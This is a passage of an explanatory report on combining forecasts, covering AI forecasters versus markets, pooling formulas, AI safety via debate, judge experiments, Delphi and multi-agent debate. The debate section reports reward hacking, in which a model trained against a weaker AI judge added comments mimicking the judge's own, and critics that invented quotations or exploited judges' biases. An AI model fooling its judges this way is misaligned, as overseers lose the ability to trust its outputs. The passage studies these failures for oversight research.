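| A supervisor agent investigates the disagreements | 0.1125 |

Simply asking a language model to weigh the ten arguments was less accurate than averaging the numbers. The researchers found that models gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

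The supervisor agent first looks for points on which the ten agents disagree, such as how often similar events have happened. It then searches for facts that could settle those points and revises the forecast. The system uses the revised forecast if the supervisor rates its confidence in it as high, and otherwise keeps the plain average.

The supervisor improved on the average by only 0.0015. The complete system, which also extremizes its forecasts, scored 0.1076. The plain average scored the same after extremizing alone, so it isn't clear how much of the supervisor's gain remains in the complete system.

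On the same questions, the median superforecaster forecast scored 0.1110, statistically tied with the AI's 0.1076. The median forecast from a survey of the public scored 0.1451. The superforecaster median came from about eight people per question, and as few as three on some, so a larger panel might have done better. The AI kept its small lead even when the researchers extremized the human forecasts (moved them toward 0% or 100%) by the factor that gave those forecasts their best score.

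Many of the events had already happened when the AI forecast them, so its searches could have found later articles that revealed the answer. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. To check the effect on a simpler version of the system, they replaced its forecast with 0.50 on every question where an automated reviewer had flagged at least five possible leaks. Its score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

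Busy markets were a harder test for the AI. The researchers had it forecast 322 questions about politics, economics and technology from a popular exchange, each as of five dates. The market price was more accurate, scoring 0.1106 to the AI's 0.1258 (lower is better). In a smaller live test on 64 markets, the AI scored 0.1002 and the price 0.1111, but 64 outcomes are too few to show which was better.

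The AI was less accurate than the price on the 322 questions, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The best mix gave a third of the weight to the AI and two thirds to the price, and scored 0.106. The researchers tested each forecast with weights fitted to the others, which guards against choosing weights that only suit past data.

### When a weaker forecast improves a mix

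Call the weaker forecaster's Brier score A and the better one's M. Let D be the average squared difference between their two forecasts. If the weaker forecaster gets a weight of w in a linear pool, the pool scores

wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D.

The first two terms are the weighted average of the two scores. The last term is the benefit of disagreement, the same effect that made the average of the five bridge forecasts score better than its members did on average. The weight that gives the lowest score is

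w = 1/2 − (A − M) / (2D).

The weaker forecaster should get some weight whenever A − M is smaller than D. At the best weight w, the mix scores w²D better than the stronger forecaster alone. A slightly worse forecaster can therefore be valuable, but only if they often disagree with the stronger one.

For the AI and the busy markets, A − M is 0.0152. A weight of 0.33 then implies that D was about 0.045, so the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points. The formula predicts that the mix would improve on the market by about 0.005 and score 0.106, which matches the reported result.

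Equal weights would have scored about 0.107, so most of the gain did not require estimating the weights. The estimate of the AI's weight was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.47.

In the bridge example, Carla's weight in a mix with the first AI system depends heavily on how much their forecasts usually differ. Her past score is 0.25 and the AI's is 0.15, a gap of 0.10. If their forecasts usually differ by 0.40, as they do on the bridge, D is 0.16 and Carla gets 19% of the weight. The combined forecast is then 0.725 instead of the AI's 0.80. If they usually differ by 0.30, D is 0.09 and she gets no weight.

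Carla could get this weight without knowing anything useful. Someone who always says 0.50 has the same record, and mixing 0.50 into any overconfident forecaster's estimates makes their estimates more accurate. A test of whether people add knowledge to an AI should therefore correct the AI's calibration first.

### When mixing doesn't help

Alur and colleagues also found a case where adding the market price to the AI forecast did not help. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, the AI scored 0.075 and the price 0.097. In hindsight, the best weight for the price was about 0.14, which by the formula above would improve the AI's score by less than 0.001. When the researchers tested the mix on questions left out of the fitting, it scored 0.079, worse than the AI alone. With so few questions, errors in estimating the weights worsened the score by more than mixing could improve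 it.

The AI also seems to have already taken the market price into account. Elsewhere the paper reports that it scored 0.085 on these questions without market prices and 0.075 with them. An older AI forecaster used prices less well. It scored 0.109 on the same questions, although it could have scored about 0.096 by repeating the price given in its instructions.

A tournament on new businesses gives stronger reason for caution about adding people to AI. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Language models compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers experienced in evaluating business options, and asked three investors with MBA training to rank all 30 projects without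 using technology.

The projects hadn't finished raising money, so nobody could have looked up the answers. The researchers measured how closely each predicted ranking matched the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. Neither crowds nor teams that combined people with AI beat it.

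The size of the gap may explain why. An equal average of the best model's ranking and a human ranking that scores 0.45 beats the model alone only if the correlation between the two rankings is below about 0.3, which is hard to meet when both track the same outcome. If the human ranking scores 0.04, an equal average is worse than the model at almost any correlation. Giving the human ranking less weight might still help, but thirty projects provide little data for estimating that weight.

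Mixed teams also faced a harder test in the tournament than a real decision-maker would. The researchers compared them with the model that turned out to be best, and nobody knew beforehand which one that would be. The winner's score is also uncertain, because all 870 comparisons depended on the same 30 outcomes. By a standard approximation, a score of 0.74 on 30 projects is compatible with a true value from about 0.50 to 0.87.

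In its spring contest, Metaculus used separate qualifying questions to choose bots for its teams in advance. The bot that ranked first on those questions trailed the professionals by 4.5 points when it forecast alone. Teams of the top two to ten bots trailed by only about 2 points, though the differences were small enough to be partly noise. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse, because the team forecast was a median that weighted every bot equally and weaker bots began to outnumber the strong ones.

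## How does a debate let a judge weigh reasons?

We can weight Carla's forecast by the money she stakes or her track record without learning why she says 0.40. If she has read an inspection report that describes a serious fault, even 0.40 could be too high. If she is only protecting her ferry, her forecast may deserve no weight.

One way to find out is to have two advocates argue the question in front of a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed doing this with AI systems, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems each state an answer to the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and developers train both to win. (Discussions among several AI systems as equals also go by the name "debate",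 but they have no separate judge.)

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Suppose the bridge can't open until all 1,024 of its welds pass inspection. One AI system, the defender, claims that they all have. The other, the challenger, knows that one has failed. The judge has no time to read 1,024 inspection records.

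The defender, who claims that all 1,024 welds in the bridge passed, first has to say how many passed in each half. The two numbers must add up to 1,024, but a weld failed, so at least one number is false. The challenger points to the false one, and the defender must split that half's count in the same way. After ten rounds, they are arguing about a single weld. The judge opens that weld's record, sees that it failed and declares the challenger the winner. If every weld had passed, the challenger would have had to dispute a true count in each round, and the last record would have proved the defender right.

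Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Most arguments don't divide so neatly, but debaters can still narrow them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate between two AI systems over whether a large software change works. The dispute narrows to one function, then to one step in it, and finally to which version of a code library the company has installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the software.

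Carla's 600 units of money and her poor record carry no formal weight in a debate. Nine extra accounts wouldn't help her, because repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. Her influence depends on whether her report holds up against the other side's rebuttal. Money could still matter if she hired a better AI advocate than her opponents could afford. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent can't refute, so they suggest using the same model for both sides.

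### What a limited judge can decide

A judge who can make only quick checks can normally confirm only answers that come with a short proof, such as a completed sudoku. Irving and colleagues proved that, by listening to a debate, the same judge could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. This class of problems, called PSPACE, includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players play perfectly.

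The proof assumes optimal play, meaning that both debaters always make the best possible statement, however much computing that takes. A debate follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, so it is good evidence about the rest only if the loser would have switched to a better line had one existed. The judge must also make the final check correctly, and the debaters must be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every such problem.

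They also ran a small test with handwritten digits. A simple program that saw six random pixels of an image named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance, because it could change its claim to suit the pixels already shown.

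Forecasts are harder to debate than digits or welds because they usually rest on many weak pieces of evidence. The weather, the builder's past delays and the state of the welds may all affect when the bridge opens, and a single line of argument covers only one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarize all the evidence, and the opponent could then challenge the summary at any point. They say it isn't clear that this works when the pieces of evidence don't combine in a simple way.

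### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments assign the two debaters opposite answers and compare debate with a single adviser, an AI system that argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong about half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations. Software checked the quotations against the text.

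For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. The debaters ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

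| Human judges | Correct before and after a single adviser | Correct before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

(In the first row, the 60% comes from judges who answered without any help.)

Debate did better than a single adviser in all three studies, and its benefit was largest when the debaters could quote from a story the judges didn't have. In the newest study, people who saw a debate improved by 16 points but finished only 7.6 points above guessing. With about a hundred people in each experiment, that final score could be due to chance. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate beat a single adviser by 4 to 10 points.

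Debate may help partly by protecting people from bad advice. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of sessions with a debate.

The judges also said how confident they were, so they can be scored as forecasters. Their Brier score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and much worse after a single adviser. Judges who claimed 70% confidence in every verdict would have scored 0.21 after a debate, so the real judges were too sure of themselves. Their confidence may still be useful for ranking verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' data, 61% of all judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

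Treating a verdict as one more piece of evidence is therefore safer than treating it as the answer. Suppose the forecast that the bridge will be on time is 0.66, and a judge who is right 70% of the time decides after a debate that it will be late. If the verdict is independent of the evidence behind the forecasts, Bayes' rule divides the odds by 70/30, and the forecast falls to 0.45. If the judge is right only 57.6% of the time, it falls to 0.59.

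### Experiments with AI judges

AI judges also did better with debates in Khan and colleagues' reading test. They answered 48% of questions correctly without help, 54% with a single adviser and 76% with a debate. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several drafts of each argument and keep the most convincing one. This made the judges more accurate with debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

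*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the benefit extended to mathematics, coding, logic and other subjects. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks, but the adviser was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, it helped a little or not at all.

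In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges programming and logic problems together with a stronger model's answer. In their version of debate, a critic reads the answer and may agree with it, so no debater has to defend a claim it would otherwise reject. Adding the critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers, and had no clear effect in the other two.

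The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two failed pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and described the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

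Carro and colleagues' AI judges had mixed results too. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, adding comments to its solutions that were made to look like the judge's own, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. Training a critic alongside the model raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near that peak. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

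### Judges who respond to style

A trained critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early versions of the same experiment, critics won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solution they were criticising, and the judge often believed them. Letting the other side reply made the judge more accurate.

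Human judges respond to style as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) created 68 debates about detective stories, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias in human judgment. The rewritten arguments were longer, used jargon, contained logical fallacies or leaned heavily on the first information the judge heard. Among 369 participants, the rewrites moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong.

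The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average attempt at manipulation might have less effect. But training debaters to win would select for persuasive writing in much the same way. Only 30% of participants could say which side's arguments were biased, and those who could were less likely to believe that side.

Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may partly reflect differences between the stories, because the study used only four and kept the speaking order fixed within each. Order can also affect AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger AI judges changed their verdicts less often than weaker ones when the two answers swapped places, but still sometimes did.

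Simple measures such as word limits, software that checks quotations, and running each debate in both orders can partly fix some of these problems. Liu and colleagues also suggest checklists that direct judges to the evidence. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave only other reasons. But this may be because better judges pay more attention to evidence, so a checklist might not help everyone else.

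### Arguments too long to check

The challenger won the weld dispute because it knew which weld had failed. In other cases, a debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one range must contain a factor, but can only guess which one to challenge, and a wrong guess loses the debate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose in earlier experiments.

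Their answer, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the honest debater to find the mistake:

1. The prover breaks its claim into parts.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each part is true.
3. The prover picks one part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that part until they reach something a person can check.

The prover earns more the further off the estimator's probabilities are, but only if it correctly names the direction of the error. Suppose one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each range a 90% chance of being free of factors. The range the prover picks probably has none, so the estimate is off by only 0.10. If the prover hides the mistake among ten parts again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little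 from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

This protection makes some true claims harder to defend. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee a win for an honest prover only if small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it holds even if a few are flawed. An argument that needs all of its hundred steps to be true is more fragile, because a 1% chance of error in each could leave the conclusion with no support. The protocol may reject such an argument even when it is correct.

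The estimator also needs a lot of computation, which in the proof grows at least eightfold with each extra part in a step. The guarantee is therefore practical only when each step has few parts. The original version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the researchers found and fixed by changing the definition of a stable argument.

### When both debaters miss the same problem

Neither protocol helps if both debaters overlook the same thing. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, a judge is choosing between holidays in Alaska and Bali. Bali sounds better until one debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. If neither debater thinks of the passport, the judge will choose Bali, and nothing in the debate will suggest that anything is missing.

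Using the same model on both sides keeps the debaters evenly matched but makes this failure more likely. Suppose an AI system overlooks this kind of problem one time in five. Two systems with independent errors would both overlook it 4% of the time, while two copies could both overlook it up to 20% of the time. Different models might catch more, but if one is much stronger, it may win with false claims. Different models can also share errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI judges, the most accurate judges made most of the same mistakes.

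### Questions that never resolve

Suppose the bridge opens late, and the city wants to know whether another builder would have finished on time. Nobody will observe the answer, so a prediction market on the question could never pay out in the ordinary way, and no one could compute a Brier score for the forecasts. A debate can still produce a verdict, because the judge may be able to check the claims the answer depends on, such as whether the other builder had enough cranes that spring.

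It is hard to know whether to trust the verdict. A city could test its judges on similar questions with known answers and assume that their accuracy carries over. Kenton and colleagues say of their training experiment that this may fail where there are no firm answers, because a plausible but false argument may be much harder to recognise there than in mathematics. However, accuracy in their experiment stayed high when training continued past its peak. This helps with such questions because developers can't see when a model's accuracy has peaked without known answers.

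Sometimes the right verdict is that nobody can tell which answer is right. Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by arguing this, but only if it shows why the question is too hard to settle. If judges accept that argument too easily, debaters will use it every time.

A market could also pay out according to a debate's verdict, which would let people bet on questions that never resolve. Traders would then profit by predicting the judge's mistakes, and someone like Carla would have another reason to cause those mistakes.

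### What a verdict costs

Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, or about $18 an hour, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes, which would cost $3.30 at that rate. Both amounts are small next to the subsidy of up to $173 for one of the automated markets described earlier. But a single verdict is often wrong, and each additional judge adds to the cost. Khan and colleagues' study used more than a thousand hours of human work, which would cost about $18,000 at the same rate.

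In theory, a judge needs to read only part of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially the same class of problems as the earlier theorem, the number of places a judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the size adds a fixed number of checks, just as doubling the number of welds adds one more round to the bridge dispute. Both theorems assume ideal debaters.

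AI judges remove most of the human work, and shorter debates reduce the rest. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, at least for models that aren't training on the results. Training with debate is slower than training without it, partly because the model has to learn to criticise as well as answer. Once trained, though, the model could answer questions without a debate each time.

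## Do groups that argue judge better than groups that vote?

The five bridge forecasters could also talk to each other instead of using a judge. If Carla has read an inspection report and Ana has seen the builder's schedule, each can tell the others, and all five can revise their forecasts using both. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't let them share this evidence. In the earlier coin example, two forecasts of 2/3 didn't show whether the experts had watched the same flip, but either expert could have asked the other.

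Discussion can also remove independence. In the first section's example, averaging five independent forecasts cut the typical error from 0.20 to about 0.09. If the five forecasters talk until they all give the same answer, averaging no longer reduces the error. The discussion itself then has to more than halve each person's error to match the average they could have had without talking.

### Anonymous rounds

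The Delphi method tries to keep the exchange of information while limiting social pressure. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Ted Gordon developed it in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. On the bridge question it would work like this:

1. Each forecaster privately sends an organiser a probability and the reasons for it.
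2. The organiser summarises the answers and sends the summary to everyone, without names.
3. The forecasters reconsider and answer again, for a set number of rounds.
4. The organiser combines the final answers, usually by taking an average or a median.

*Individuals vs. BARD* explains that anonymity reduces the influence of powerful or dogmatic members. But anonymity doesn't protect the group from a well-written false argument, and it can hide that two matching replies came from copies of one AI model.

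### When people see each other's numbers

Delphi shows people a summary of other people's answers, which can itself be harmful. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested 144 people on simple estimation tasks and found that even mild social influence made their estimates less diverse without making the group more accurate.

They describe two further effects of seeing other people's estimates. Suppose five people estimate that the bridge will open in 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100 days, and the right answer is 45. After seeing each other's numbers, they revise to 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The average is still 70, so it is no less accurate. But the range of estimates no longer includes the right answer, which misleads anyone who relies on that range. The five people also become more confident, because they now seem to agree.

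Other studies have found that social influence helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a modelling study, argues that whether influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

### When people discuss their reasons

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people in an auditorium eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The audience then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

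The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. A second chance to think doesn't explain this, since averages improved by less than 3% on questions nobody had discussed.

However, a single group's answer was not significantly better than the plain average of its five members' first answers. Discussion had an advantage only when the researchers combined several groups. It brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, so the groups' errors could still cancel. Averaging the final answers of people who were each from a different group gave 26% less error than averaging those of people from the same group. This suggests holding several separate discussions and averaging the results, which a city with only five forecasters can't do.

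### Why copies may gain nothing from talking

AI developers often have several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, a process they call multi-agent debate. The group's final answer is usually the one that most agents give. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of the discussion from the effect of the vote. They start with a model of agents that all hold the same initial belief:

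1. Each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose five agents each have 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.60.
2. Each agent picks an answer at random, with chances that match its belief. On average, three of the five pick the right one.
3. Every agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. If all five were right, belief in the right answer rises to 8/10. If only one was, it falls to 4/10.
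4. On average, an agent adds 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Its expected new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.60.

The same is true of every later round. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value.

Voting does better than arguing. If five agents are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. In this example, a round of discussion before the vote lowers that to 66.7%, because all the agents' later answers depend on which answers happened to come up in the first round.

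The model leaves out the best argument for discussion, since its agents count answers without learning anything from the reasons behind them. Real AI agents do read the reasons, so Choi and colleagues also ran experiments. Five copies of a small model took seven tests of arithmetic, reasoning, knowledge and judging which of two replies people prefer. The table gives average accuracy, using the best-scoring version of each kind of discussion:

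| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Agents discuss, then vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| A central agent merges the answers | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Agents vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting alone produced a larger gain than voting and discussion combined. The Qwen result depends heavily on arithmetic, though, where voting scored 99% and the best discussion method 76%. On the other six tests they were level, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With Llama, voting still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded.

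These are small, older models, but a larger version of Qwen gave a similar result on the two tests the researchers repeated. Brenne and Meske (2026) also found in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* that combining repeated answers from one model, without discussion, reduced its errors on estimation tasks.

Debate goes wrong partly because agents abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues made Qwen agents keep any right answer they reached, accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, but this method requires already knowing the answers. A practical substitute, in which agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, reached 75.8%, still slightly below a plain vote.

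### Groups of different models

Discussion seems to help more when group members differ. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) highlights findings that discussion helped groups of different models but not groups of copies of the same model, and that giving agents separate evidence kept them from following each other to one answer (herding).

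The first finding comes from Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*. Groups of three AI models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and revised once. The score is the average log loss of the group's median forecast, where lower is better:

| Group | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
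| Different models, separate information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies, separate information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The improvement in the first row is like raising the probability assigned to what actually happened from 0.606 to 0.618. It is the only significant result of the four, and it would not be significant after correcting for all four tests. The study couldn't properly test whether groups benefit from pooling evidence, because the extra information didn't significantly improve even the models' initial forecasts.

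A newer study strengthens the case for mixing models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room in groups of three. The models exchanged messages averaging seven words until they agreed or had talked for ten rounds. On all four kinds of task, the agreed answers were more accurate than the averages of the members' first answers. Groups of copies of the same model, tested on only two of those tasks (estimating the number of disks in a jar and reviewing research papers), gained nothing from talking.

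In the jar task, models that only saw each other's numbers improved, unlike the people in the 2011 experiment. Models that discussed the numbers improved more.

For the 2026 football World Cup, the groups predicted the winners of the tournament's 12 groups and the results of 32 knockout matches. The average of four groups' forecasts beat the average of their members' 12 independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 questions. The groups' average was about as accurate as Polymarket's prices, although the models had no access to news.

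The mixed groups still did worse than their best member on three of the four tasks. Google's model alone beat them on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's alone beat them on the papers, where Google's was the weakest. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that discussion is useful because nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best. But an organiser with enough scored questions of the same kind might know, and could then give that model most of the weight.

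### Giving members different evidence

Copies of one model can still differ in what they have read. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini up to 20 documents on each of 250 Polymarket questions. All three agents read the more relevant half, and each also read a separate share of the rest. They then exchanged reasons and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities, and revised their forecasts.

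Before any recalibration, the average forecast had a Brier score of 0.1647 (lower is better). When every agent read everything and could also see the others' probabilities, it scored 0.1815. In that version, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of the agents' disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

Discussion contributed little to the better result. The agents with separate documents scored 0.1698 before they exchanged anything and 0.1647 afterward, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

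Hiding the probabilities may also matter as much as dividing the documents. When all the agents read everything but exchanged only reasons, they scored 0.1649, almost the same as with separate documents. On a second set of 231 questions, however, agents with separate documents did clearly better, scoring 0.2212 against 0.2426. The gains are also modest relative to the base rate. A forecaster who always gave the share of each set's questions that ended in "yes" would have scored 0.1782 on the first set and 0.2290 on the second.

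### Three uses for written reasons

After the bridge forecasters write down their reasons, they can read one another's and revise their forecasts. Alternatively, a supervisor can read all the reasons and settle on one forecast, or someone can score each forecaster's reasons and give more weight to the forecasts with better ones.

The studies above support revision when the members differ, though the gains in forecasting are small. The evidence for supervisors is mixed. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor improved on a plain average by only 0.0015. A version of that system that Li and colleagues ran on their 250 questions scored 0.1897, worse than ordinary discussion. The original supervisor can look for new facts to settle a disagreement, but this one couldn't, because everyone in the test worked from the same documents. The central agents in Choi and colleagues' experiments also had only the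 other agents' answers to work with, and on average they did worse than a single agent.

Scoring rationales has the weakest support of the three methods. The nearest test in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) weighted AI agents' votes by their stated confidence. This did slightly better than an unweighted vote after the researchers corrected the confidence figures, but stated confidence doesn't measure how well an agent reasons.

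Some benchmarks audit the reasons given for a forecast by checking whether the evidence available at the time supports the forecast. Xu and colleagues warn that passing such an audit doesn't show that the written reasons produced the forecast. They cite a study in which many AI forecasts were largely settled before the model had written any reasoning. Anyone who wants to use rationale scores as weights should therefore first check on resolved questions whether forecasts with higher-scoring rationales are more accurate.

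### A persuasive member who is wrong

Suppose the right forecast for the bridge is 0.66, the plain average, but Carla invents a convincing story about a failed weld to defend her 0.40.

If the other four each move halfway toward her, they end at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60, and the average falls to 0.53. By telling her story, she has gained as much influence as she had in the market with 60% of the money. The forecasts now range from 0.40 to 0.60 instead of 0.40 to 0.80, so the group looks more certain. Real groups also follow confident speakers. In a laboratory follow-up by Navajas and colleagues, participants gave this between 6 and 7 out of 10 for how much it had contributed to their group's answers, though they rated sharing arguments higher.

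With a supervisor, Carla has to fool only one reader. The forecast could fall to 0.40 if she succeeds and stays at 0.66 if she fails. The AIA system replaces the average only when its supervisor is highly confident, but that doesn't help if the story makes the supervisor confident.

If a scorer is impressed enough to give Carla three times the weight of each other member, the forecast falls only to 0.59, because nobody else has changed their mind. Weighting also limits how much the group can gain when she is right. If the weld really has failed and the true chance is 0.10, no set of weights can bring the forecast below her 0.40. Members who revise their forecasts, or a supervisor who believes her, could reach 0.10.

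Collecting everyone's forecast before the discussion can make a false story easier to catch. If the average drops from 0.66 to 0.53 during the discussion, the organiser can ask which claim caused the change and check it against the weld's inspection record.

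## How often do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Both AI systems in the bridge example forecast 0.80, but the forecasts alone can't show whether the systems reached that number independently. Their past errors give some evidence. Error correlation is the degree to which two contributors are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together.

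### Counting independent opinions

Suppose n contributors make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r. If r is 0, the average of their errors has 1/n of the variance of a single contributor's error. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each error now overlaps with the n − 1 others. The average is therefore only as reliable as the average of

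n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent contributors. This is the effective number of contributors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit the idea to the statistician Leslie Kish.

| Actual number | Effective number if r = 0.2 | Effective number if r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.29 |
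| No limit | 5 | 1.30 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never passes it. With a correlation of 0.2, no crowd can match six independent people. In the first section's example, averaging five independent forecasts cut the typical error from 0.20 to 0.09. With a correlation of 0.2, the error falls only to 0.12, and with 0.77 only to 0.18.

The formula also works with the average correlation across all pairs. If the two AI systems in the bridge example are copies and everyone else errs independently, one of the ten pairs has a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0. The average is 0.1, so the five contributors count as about 3.6 independent ones.

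When models share causes of error, adding more of them to a vote improves accuracy only up to a limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) analyses models whose errors depend partly on a shared hidden factor, such as question difficulty. If each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores that determine their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even the best way of combining an unlimited number of models gets 12% of questions wrong.

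### Three models and 568 questions

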